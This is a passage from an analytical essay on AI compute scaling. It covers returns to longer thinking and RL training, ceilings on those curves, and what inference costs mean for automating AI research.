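Newer models gained less from splitting a compute budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one. This suggests that recent models don't just start over repeatedly during a long run, though the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

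The comparison may be biased against long runs. To avoid loops, the researchers stopped a run after three successive answers that meant the same thing. Many single runs therefore ended with most of their tokens unused, while using ten separate runs let the model start over ten times.

### Where the gains flatten

McFadyen and colleagues also raised token budgets well beyond the usual limit for each test. Dividing each gain by the logarithm of the increase in tokens gives the slopes in the last column.

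| Test | Increase in tokens per run | Average gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

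The slope on TerminalBench is close to that on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the largest budget. The total gain looks negligible only because the budget rose by so little. On HealthBench, by contrast, none of the models gained much from 600 times the usual number of tokens.

All of these slopes are well below the 30 points per tenfold increase on the o1 thinking chart, partly because they start where ordinary testing stops, after the models have solved the easier problems. The slopes also vary widely between models. The FrontierMath gain, for example, was 11.7 points, give or take 11.

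Models often stop improving because they start repeating themselves before they run out of tokens. When models got no feedback on whether their answers were right, more than 90% of runs on every test except TerminalBench ended for this reason. Telling models whether each answer was right kept the search going in some cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it.

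A flat curve can also mean that a model has almost finished the task. In The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 stages, the curves for the oldest and newest of the five models levelled off before the limit of 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was probably stuck, whereas the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the stages.

A model may also be limited by how much thinking per task it did in training. Tillman argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not make good use of much more thinking per task than they had practised. To measure how far newer models get past this limit, he defines a training level, the compute per task below which 99% of the training compute was spent. The ceiling is the multiple of the training level at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain past the training level as a fraction of what the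 earlier trend predicted, so a model that gains 10 points where the trend predicted 20 has a slope of 0.5. Tillman thinks that laboratories began to master training models to use more thinking than they practised only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields, and that ceilings of 1,000 times the training level or more are possible.

The curve may also flatten once a model fills its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. GPT-5.6 Sol's window holds a million tokens, and to think for longer, the model has to replace earlier thoughts with a summary. Ord guesses that the slope falls slightly at that point, but most published curves end before it. McFadyen and colleagues' models summarised their work whenever the text in view passed 130,000 tokens, and their scores on TerminalBench kept rising. This is only weak evidence against flattening, because the token totals count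 text again each time a model rereads it, and so overstate how long the model thinks.

Public test results also show a limit. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models into bands by the number of tokens they used on four tests and averaged the ten best scores in each band. Among the models released in each half-year, these averages flattened or fell beyond some number of tokens, and that number has generally grown over time. But each band contains different models, so a few weak models in the highest band could make it look as if extra tokens had stopped helping.

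In cybersecurity, many models until recently levelled off early because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. In tests with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models since November 2025 could productively use inference budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

### People with more time

In a 2026 post, Ord asks whether an AI benefits as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times as long on a task. The best-known early comparison is RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024. It gave people and models the same machine-learning research tasks with various time limits. On a chart with a logarithmic time axis, the human line rose more steeply than the lines for o1-preview and several versions of Claude. Forethought cited the human line as an example of what real progress in inference scaling would look like.

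Those models are two years old, but AISI's 2026 results allow a rough comparison with newer ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports time horizons on cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate, whereas METR uses 50%. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and that of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

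With twenty times the tokens, models could thus complete tasks six or seven times as long. If this follows a power law, the exponent is between 0.60 and 0.65, and ten times the tokens lets models complete tasks four to four and a half times as long. A competent person's exponent is 1 by definition, since the horizon measures a task's length by the time people need to complete it. Models therefore still gain less from extra tokens than people do from extra time, at least on these tasks.

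AISI's other figures are harder to reconcile. Across 289 cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI reports that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, with a fitted exponent of about 0.7 to 1. An exponent of 1 would mean that the effort a task requires grows as fast for models as for people. But AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task. By those figures, a thousandfold increase in tokens brings a sixtyfold increase in task length, or about fourfold for every tenfold increase in tokens, which agrees with the time horizons.

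Even fourfold is a much better return than a log-linear chart suggests. A test score is the number of tasks a model can do. If task lengths are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, each fourfold increase in the longest feasible length adds the same number of points. The score then rises with the logarithm of compute while the longest feasible length grows as a power of compute. Whether returns look poor therefore depends partly on whether we measure them in points or in hours of human work.

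Longer tasks can still take a lot of compute. With an exponent of 0.6, a model needs about 46 times as many tokens to do a task ten times as long. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing software, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. Earlier models could not make the same progress.

### Whether the slope is improving

AISI's results suggest that newer models get more out of extra tokens. Across models released over the past year, time horizons grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

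In Ruiloba Portilla's four tests, by contrast, slopes fell steadily on the AIME, where high scores leave little room for improvement, and fluctuated on the others. He also compared two OpenAI models of different sizes, released on the same day, at low and high thinking settings. The larger model gained about five times as much from longer thinking on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. More training may therefore steepen the line on hard tests. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that the returns to repeated tries can depend on how far training has gone.

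A later plateau can look like a steeper slope. Suppose two models each gain 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, but one levels off at a million tokens and the other keeps improving up to 10 million. Between 100,000 and 10 million tokens, the first gains 10 points and the second gains 20. Someone who tested only those two budgets would conclude that the second model's line was twice as steep. AISI's comparison of time horizons at two budgets has this weakness.

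To settle the question, researchers would need to run several generations of models on the same new tasks, with the same tools and at least five token budgets for each. They could then measure the slope on the rising part of each model's accuracy curve and record separately where it flattens. For comparison, they would also need to plot each model's accuracy when the same total tokens are split among many short tries. Schaeffer and colleagues' method could reduce the compute needed for this comparison, since it forecasts the results of many tries from the spread of success rates in a smaller sample. On their synthetic data, it used 100 to 10,000 times less compute than fitting the curve directly.

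The tasks should also come with the times skilled people take to do them, so that researchers can measure progress in task length. If the exponent stays near 0.6, a hundredfold increase in tokens will make feasible tasks about 16 times as long. If models come to use tokens as well as people use time, the same increase will make them 100 times as long.

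## How steeply reinforcement learning scales, and whether it has a ceiling

Toby Ord's estimate that RL takes 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking depends on slopes that he read off OpenAI's charts. Epoch AI thinks the charts provide too little evidence for the estimate, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes, each line has only a few points, and such trends often depend on details that outsiders cannot see. Epoch also expects the slope to have improved since. RL was a small part of the training bill when OpenAI built o1 and o3, so OpenAI had little reason to economise on it. Developers have probably since found better algorithms and built better and more varied practice tasks.

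If RL's line were twice as steep, the multiple of compute needed for a given gain would fall to its square root, from 10,000 to 100, which is no larger than the multiple needed for thinking. Epoch points to a recipe called ScaleRL, whose line is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1. The ScaleRL experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they cannot show that the slope at the frontier has doubled. But the researchers published numbers on both axes, along with a formula that separates how steeply a run improves from its ceiling.

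### A formula with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). In most of them, a model with 8 billion parameters practised on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured its pass rate on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. Apart from the first stretch of training, the pass rate followed an S-curve:

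R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the compute spent on RL so far, and R is the pass rate at that point.
- R₀ is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how abruptly the curve rises.

Each fit applies to one model and one set of training problems.

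Near C_mid, the curve is almost straight on a logarithmic axis. If x is the number of tenfold increases past C_mid, the model has made a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−Bx)) of its total gain. The slope of that fraction at x = 0 is B × ln(10) / 4, so the pass rate rises, per tenfold increase in compute, by

0.58 × B × (A − R₀)

Returns therefore look log-linear in the middle of an S-curve. The model goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain while compute grows by a factor of 16^(1/B), so a larger B makes the curve steeper but also shortens this middle section.

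| B | Share of the total gain at 1/100 of C_mid | At 1/10 | At C_mid | At 10 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 1% | 1% | 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.33 | 18% | 32% | 50% | 68% | 82% |

Khatri and colleagues measured a B of about 2 for ScaleRL. On OpenAI's longer chart, AIME accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of compute, which fits a B of about 0.33 if the curve runs from zero to 100%. ScaleRL's curve is therefore about six times as steep relative to the total gain. But a single ScaleRL run would rise from almost nothing to its ceiling within a range of compute over which OpenAI kept making progress.

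One possible reason is that OpenAI's chart joins two models, o1 and o3, and OpenAI may have changed its methods and practice problems between them. If developers raise the ceiling over time, a series of short, steep S-curves can look like one long, shallow line. Ord's slope would then depend on how quickly OpenAI improved its RL as well as on how much additional compute improves performance.

The formula has predicted the later part of a run well. Khatri and colleagues continued one run for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. The full runs were therefore only two to three times as long as the parts used for fitting. None of the experiments went far enough to show whether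 a fit holds for ten times the compute.

### Changes that moved the ceiling

The study's most striking result was that using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The extra precision reduced a mismatch that arises because large-scale RL uses one set of chips to generate attempts and another to update the parameters. The two run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL algorithms divide one probability by the other to decide how much weight an attempt should get, so small errors can distort training.

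| Change | Ceiling | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Higher precision in the last layer | 0.52 to 0.61 | no clear gain |
| Newer rule for turning rewards into parameter updates | much higher | higher |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | higher | lower at first |
| More problems per update | higher | lower at first |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | much higher | matched the 8B model with a sixth of the RL compute |
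| Generating attempts without pauses between updates | about the same | much higher |
| Different ways of normalising rewards | about the same | about the same |
| More attempts per problem, with fewer problems | about the same | about the same |

These effects are not additive. After combining the best choices into ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues undid them one at a time and trained again for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. The precision fix, which added nine points in the original recipe, now made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout. Going back to the older update rule left the ceiling about the same and lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. Three identical runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so smaller differences are within the noise.

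A measured ceiling can thus come from faults in the training method, which engineers can fix with almost no extra compute, or from limits set by the size of the model, the practice problems and the length of the attempts. Developers can raise these limits too, but a larger model or a longer attempt takes more compute, both in training and each time a customer uses the finished model. The result for longer attempts supports Ord's view that much of the gain from RL comes through longer thinking.

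Small experiments can also mislead. Runs with fewer problems per update did better early on but ended lower. Their scores on other tests stopped improving while their pass rate on the held-back problems was still rising. A laboratory that chose its recipe by how quickly short runs improved could end up with a lower ceiling.

### Telling a line from the start of a plateau

The ceiling is hard to see in advance because an S-curve and a straight line barely differ until late in a run. For example, a line might pass through 50% and gain 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, about the slope of OpenAI's longer chart. An S-curve with the same midpoint and slope that starts at 20% and levels off at 80% stays within 0.2 points of that line over a tenfold range of compute centred on the midpoint.

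| Compute relative to the midpoint | Straight line | S-curve with a ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| 100 times | 81.0% | 73.3% |
| 1,000 times | 96.5% | 77.4% |

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real data in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both a line and an S-curve to the first 200 training steps. Both fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. They then trained each copy for another 150 steps, bringing total compute to almost twice the amount used for the fits.

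The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The copy that also practised coding levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were fairly reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated between measurements. Doubling the compute covers only a short distance on a logarithmic axis, so the mathematics-only copy may still level off with more compute.

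A mathematical model in the same paper helps explain why both formulas fit. In it, the language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and RL raises the probability of choosing strategies that work. Neither formula matches the resulting curve exactly, but both stay within about 1% of it as long as the probability of choosing a working strategy changes by no more than 30 percentage points. A good straight-line fit over a limited range is therefore no evidence against a ceiling.

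Two companies reported log-linear RL curves for their own models in 2026. Meta found that Muse Spark's success rate on its training problems rose log-linearly, whether the model had one attempt or 16. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly. But Meta measured compute in training steps, and a step uses more compute when the model's attempts are longer. Muse Spark's solutions grew longer, then shorter, then longer again, so the curve could have a different slope if plotted against the number of operations.

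Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes log-linear gains over thousands of RL steps in mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. The model had seen no written reasoning before RL began, and it scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME by the end. This period of improvement is among the longest on record, but it spanned several runs with a changing recipe. When training collapsed, the engineers collected about a million of the model's successful reasoning traces, trained a fresh copy on them and resumed RL. They used the same method to move to newer base models. They also repeatedly doubled the maximum length of an attempt, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

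Given Khatri and colleagues' results, a better base model and longer attempts should each raise the ceiling. Microsoft's long log-linear trend could therefore consist of several S-curves, each begun before the last had flattened. Developers can apparently keep such a trend going for a long time, but it depends on improvements that the compute axis doesn't show, which complicates forecasting.

In a rare breakdown of RL compute, Microsoft AI also reports that its largest RL job used 4,864 chips, of which 4,096 generated attempts and 768 updated the model. Most RL compute therefore goes to inference, so methods that make tokens cheaper for customers also make RL cheaper. This shifts the RL scaling curve to the left but does not make it steeper.

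### Bigger models and more pretraining

The returns to RL also depend on the model it starts from. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They tracked L, the share of test problems that a model got wrong, and found that for a model with N parameters

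log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

E(N) sets the starting level and k(N) is the learning rate, in the sense of how quickly errors fall as compute grows. Larger models learned faster, but with diminishing gains:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

A model with N₀ parameters learns at half the maximum rate, K_max, and much larger models approach that maximum. The improvement beyond 32 billion parameters was small. For part of the compute range, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one, because a smaller model gets through more training steps with the same compute. The same formulas fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

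Tan and colleagues call this relationship log-linear, but both of its axes are logarithmic, so it is a power law in the error rate, like the pretraining curves. It has no ceiling below 100%, since errors fall towards zero as compute grows. On the ScaleRL curve, the distance to its ceiling, A, shrinks as a power of compute late in training. The two formulas therefore agree about the late part of a run if A is 100%, but if A is 61%, the ScaleRL curve levels off there while the power law keeps rising towards 100%. Each formula fitted its own data very well, so a good fit is again weak evidence about the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues also tried power laws and found the S-curve more stable.

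*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that more pretraining helps RL. The researchers trained small models on records of human chess games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then applied RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after a given amount of RL, and models that had seen more games in pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The number of parameters affected this gain less. A language model with a billion parameters, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

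This complicates Ord's exchange rates between pretraining and RL, which assume a fixed return for each kind of compute. If pretraining makes the RL line steeper, increasing both brings more than the sum of the separate gains. OpenAI reportedly built o1 and o3 on the same base model, GPT-4o, so the slope between them may not hold for RL on other base models. However, the chess models had at most a billion parameters, and the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

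The researchers fitted straight lines because most of the chess runs ended too early to reveal a ceiling. They could estimate a ceiling only for models with 20 million parameters. Among those models, too, a lower pretraining loss went with a higher ceiling.

The supply of practice problems may also be a limit, but problems can be reused. Tan and colleagues held the total amount of practice constant and found no significant harm from using each problem 25 times. At 100 times, the models began to overfit. Realistic tasks are harder to obtain than mathematics problems. Microsoft AI started with 4.87 million suitable code changes from public software projects and could turn only 265,617 of them, about 5%, into working practice tasks with reliable checks. Its engineers then wrote more problems for some of the projects whose original tasks had failed.

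### New abilities or better odds

RL's ceiling depends on whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. In the second case, the model's accuracy after RL cannot exceed the share of problems the base model would eventually solve with repeated tries.

Researchers usually test whether RL broadens the range of problems a model can solve by comparing the trained model with its base model, first with one try per problem and then with many. Cheng and colleagues cite opposite findings from 2025. Yue and colleagues found that RL models solved more problems than their base models with a few tries, but fewer with a large number. ProRL, which trained for much longer than usual, reported that RL did broaden the range of problems a model could solve. Cheng and colleagues got both results with the same trained model. On the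 2024 AIME, their mathematics-trained Qwen did better than its base model with one try and worse with 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024.

RL may have produced the BoxNet result by making solutions the base model could already find more likely, without adding a new ability. Suppose the base model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each try, and RL raises it to 1 in 500. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 tries then rises from about 10% to 87%. Likewise, RL can lower the score at 1,024 tries by making a rare but valid approach even rarer.

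Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from the base model and the RL model, and found that the average number of distinct approaches fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. The base model may still be able to use those approaches, because a sample of 16 would miss an approach it uses 5% of the time in 44% of cases.

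The newest evidence concerns agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools over many steps. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their finished versions on three sets of agent tasks, giving the base models a simple prompt and a more forgiving way to call tools. The finished models were far better with one try, but by 128 tries the base models had often overtaken them. One might have expected RL to matter most on these tasks, because ordinary text contains few examples of such work. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, Gemma 4 31B's 128 tries at each task came out as follows:

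| Result of 128 tries | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Training made the model reliable on a quarter of the tasks and apparently unable to solve almost half. The base versions of larger models generally needed fewer tries to catch up with the finished ones. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter base model needed about three tries, while the 4-billion one had not caught up after 128. These results cover everything developers do after pretraining, because the companies do not disclose how much of it was RL. Oh and colleagues switched off the finished models' long thinking in the main comparison. Much of what RL teaches a model is how to use long thinking, so the comparison probably makes the finished models look weaker than they are in normal use.

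A language model gives some probability to every possible sequence of tokens, so a "new" solution can only be one that was too unlikely to turn up in practice. RL has trouble reaching such solutions because it learns from successes. With 16 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6%, so there is usually nothing to reinforce. Microsoft AI excludes such problems and trains only on those that the current model solves in 10% to 80% of its attempts.

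Even so, such training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model could not. As the model learns to solve problems at one level of difficulty, its success rate on slightly harder ones may rise enough for it to learn from those too. After many such steps, it could solve problems that the base model would not have solved in a million tries. AlphaGo Zero improved this much at Go through self-play, though it also relied on search.

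In the chess experiments, RL sometimes promoted a correct move on a hard puzzle from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. In other cases it strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. This helps explain why, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, success with one try kept rising while success with 16 tries hardly changed in the larger models. The models also learned to consider more moves but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with solutions longer than five moves.

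Meta's curves suggest the opposite, because reinforcement learning raised Muse Spark's chance of solving a problem within 16 tries as well as on a single try. But Meta measured this on the training problems, and 16 tries is far fewer than the hundreds at which base models have often caught up with models trained by reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is valuable even if it only makes a model succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. Raising the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 cuts the average number of attempts per success from 1,000 to two, and it makes the model useful where nobody can check a thousand answers to find the right one. But these gains stop once the model almost always solves those problems, and more RL on the same base model then adds nothing.

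### Gains outside the training domain

A curve measured on mathematics may also be a poor guide to other abilities. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics raised scores on every mathematics test, from school problems to the AIME, but barely changed scores on coding and science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

How well training transfers to other tasks seems to depend on the model as well as the subject. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse. Microsoft AI found that training on mathematics, science and competitive programming improved its model's software engineering and tool use, but training on those agent tasks did not improve its performance on single-answer science and mathematics problems.

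Microsoft trained separate models for science and mathematics, for agent tasks, and for helpfulness and safety, then merged them by training one model on their outputs. If each domain needs its own RL, a broad improvement takes several times as much compute as an improvement on one exam, but one run can cover more than one subject. When Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and code together, performance on both improved along predictable curves. Epoch AI notes that much of the effort since o1 has gone into applying RL to new domains rather than pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and coding. Gains in the new domains would hardly show up in scores on AIME, a mathematics exam.

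### Runs that could settle the slope and the ceiling

In the open experiments, the slope for RL varies with the algorithm, the base model and the stage of the run. Differences as large as those already measured would be enough to reduce Ord's multiple from 10,000 to 100. The evidence for a ceiling is firmer, at least for a fixed model, problem set and attempt length. Nobody outside the largest laboratories can tell how far those laboratories are from their ceilings, or how much it costs them to raise those ceilings.

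OpenAI could settle most of the argument about o1 and o3 by publishing its charts with the number of operations on the horizontal axis and marking where it changed the base model, the algorithm, the practice problems or the maximum length of an attempt. If the line is just as shallow between those changes, Ord's slope holds for a fixed recipe. If the line rises steeply after each change and then flattens before the next, the slope mostly reflects how often OpenAI made changes.

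An experiment could go further by training two copies of one base model over at least three orders of magnitude of RL compute. One copy would keep the same problems and attempt length throughout, while the other would get harder problems and longer attempts at set points. If only the first copy levels off, developers can get past the ceiling with harder problems and longer attempts. If both level off at about the same score, the limit probably lies in the base model, and raising it takes more pretraining. The researchers would test both copies and the base model with one try per problem and with thousands, in subjects the training covered and in subjects it didn't.

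A run with a hundred times the compute of the longest ScaleRL run would take ten million GPU-hours, which would cost $30 million at $3 an hour. Few universities could pay for that, but in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending that much on computing and infrastructure about every seven hours.

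## How much AI research the compute buys when thinking is expensive

A laboratory that wants AI to do its research has to run that AI on chips it could use for something else. If each AI has to think at great length, the chips will support fewer of them. That could make takeoff start slowly, but also sooner.

### Few copies or an early start

Ord made the case for a slow start in his 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which the developer can then use to run the model. Dario Amodei estimated in 2024 that they could run millions of copies at once. If the developer had reached the same ability through a hundredfold increase in thinking instead of a larger training run, those chips could handle only 1% as many tasks. Put another way, each copy would be slower. Amodei expected AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed,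 so with a hundred times the thinking it would match human speed at best.

Each tenfold increase in thinking can also raise the running cost by up to tenfold. On earlier trends, the first human-level systems would have cost far less than human labour, so their owner could have deployed them at a large profit and used the proceeds to rent more chips and run more copies. With the added thinking, they might instead cost more than the people they could replace. Ord thinks this might give safety researchers time to study the systems, and world leaders a chance to see them demonstrated, before they had transformed much.

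The case for an early start is that a developer doesn't need long thinking for every question. Ord calculates that a model answering a single question could write trillions of tokens, as many as it was trained on, before the cost became significant compared with the cost of training. A company could use 100,000 times the normal amount of thinking on a few important tasks and get results typical of a later generation of models, provided that performance did not level off first. AI research is an obvious candidate, because the company would pay for the thinking from its research budget and wouldn't need customers who could afford it. If prices fall tenfold a year, a laboratory willing to pay a thousand times the usual price for a result can have it three years early.

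AI companies seem to use their own models far more heavily than outsiders can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that the companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders. The figure is imprecise, and it does not separate running more agents from letting each one think longer.

Both arguments can be right because they rest on different comparisons. Ord compares expensive AI researchers with equally capable ones that arrive at the same time and cost little to run. The argument for an early start rests on a comparison with having no AI researchers until the price falls.

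### Illustration: chips worth a million dollars an hour

Suppose a laboratory sets aside chips that cost $1 million an hour to run, slightly less than 25% of Anthropic's hourly spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose also that one unit of thinking costs $1 an hour and that an AI researcher working at human pace needs 1, 30 or 1,000 units. This range is realistic because the hourly rates Ord read off METR's chart ran from $0.40 to $350.

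| Thinking per researcher | Researchers running now | Cost of each per hour | Researchers after two years of tenfold price falls | Cost of each per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1,000,000 | $1 | 100,000,000 | $0.01 |
| 30 units | 33,000 | $30 | 3,300,000 | $0.30 |
| 1,000 units | 1,000 | $1,000 | 100,000 | $10 |

In the last row, the laboratory starts with 1,000 researchers, has 10,000 after a year, and reaches a million after three years. If it waited until each one cost $1 an hour, it would have none for three years and then a million at once. If training had instead produced the same ability with one unit of thinking, it would have a million on the first day, which is the case Ord has in mind. Expensive thinking therefore slows the build-up, but it still begins well before the technology is cheap.

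The table overstates how many researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, because part of any fall in price comes from cheaper hardware. If compute becomes 1.4 times cheaper each year, as in the estimate Ord used for o3, better software accounts for about a sevenfold fall in price each year. After two years, the same chips would then run 51 times as many researchers instead of 100 times, or 51,000 in the last row. A laboratory with a fixed budget could make up the difference by buying newer chips.

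Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects something close to the first row. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he guesses that once AI has fully automated an AI company's research, the company could run about 20,000 copies of its AI at 50 times human speed. He counts research as fully automated if losing all but a handful of the human researchers would slow progress by less than 5%. The factor of 50 combines working around the clock (3 times), raw speed (5 times), better coordination (2 times), and switching between slow and fast models as needed (2 times), rounded down from 60. Together the copies would do as much work as a million human scientists who are nearly as good as the best. If each copy needed 30 times as much thinking as Greenblatt assumes, they would do the work of 33,000 such scientists, still more than any AI company employs. With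 1,000 times as much thinking, they would do the work of 1,000.

### Wages and other uses of the chips

An AI researcher that does the work of a person who costs $150 an hour is a bargain at $30 an hour but a poor buy at $1,000, unless it can also do something that people can't. If the price fell tenfold each year, it would drop from $1,000 to $150 in about ten months.

METR compared the cost of human and AI research on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. As The Decoder reports, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, with most of that time spent on ideas that fail. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run on the same task. The amount a model could spend before people became the better value, which METR calls its expenditure horizon, ranged from $0 to $3,300, well below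 the $10,000 limit. However, the models started from a record that people had already optimised heavily, and METR considers the human figure very uncertain.

Hourly wages can understate what AI labour is worth, because a company cannot always hire more good researchers or get proportionally more out of them. A better measure, which Greenblatt proposes in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is how much faster the company's technical staff would have to work without any AI assistance for the company to be just as well off. This speed-up would apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding. A company might pay far more than the usual wage for a speed-up that it could not get by hiring.

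The same chips could also run experiments, train models or serve paying customers. An AI researcher that costs $1,000 an hour has to contribute more than another $1,000 of experiments would. That is hard because new ideas need testing, and the tests require more and more compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled every year. If a laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, additional AI researchers will mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas.

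A laboratory can also rent more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Renting every AI chip in the world would therefore have increased OpenAI's compute only seven- to tenfold. If prices fell tenfold in a year, the number of AI researchers it could run would grow by as much.

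### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, is a good example of what a very large amount of inference compute can achieve. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

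The run took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for a single agent working around the clock. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second without a break and a million tokens cost $15, the run produced about 160 billion tokens and cost about $2.4 million. The true cost could be several times higher because agents also have to reread text, or lower because OpenAI doesn't pay market prices. Few customers would pay $2.4 million for one answer, but a large laboratory can easily afford it. Anthropic spends about that much on computing and infrastructure every half hour.

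It is much less clear how many of the 10,000 agents were necessary. If they had worked separately, each would have been one more independent try, and a problem ten times as hard would take 100,000 agents. Agents that divide up the work and share partial results could do much better. To measure the benefit of collaboration, OpenAI would have to give problems of similar difficulty to teams of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents.

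Good human direction may also reduce the number of agents needed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a stronger result, which needs no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

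Mathematics also suits large teams of agents unusually well, because software can check a finished proof with little compute. Testing an idea in AI research often means training a model, so ten thousand agents with ten thousand ideas would need a great deal of compute for experiments, in addition to the compute they used for thinking.

Greenblatt expects laboratories to use gains in effective compute to make AI copies faster and more able, as well as to run more of them. For a tenfold gain, meaning better methods equivalent to ten times the compute, he suggests running three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and considerably more able. The increase in ability is roughly the step from the 2,000th-best engineer to the 100th-best. Better researchers make better use of the same experiments, so they help even when chips for testing are scarce.

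### The speed-up at Anthropic

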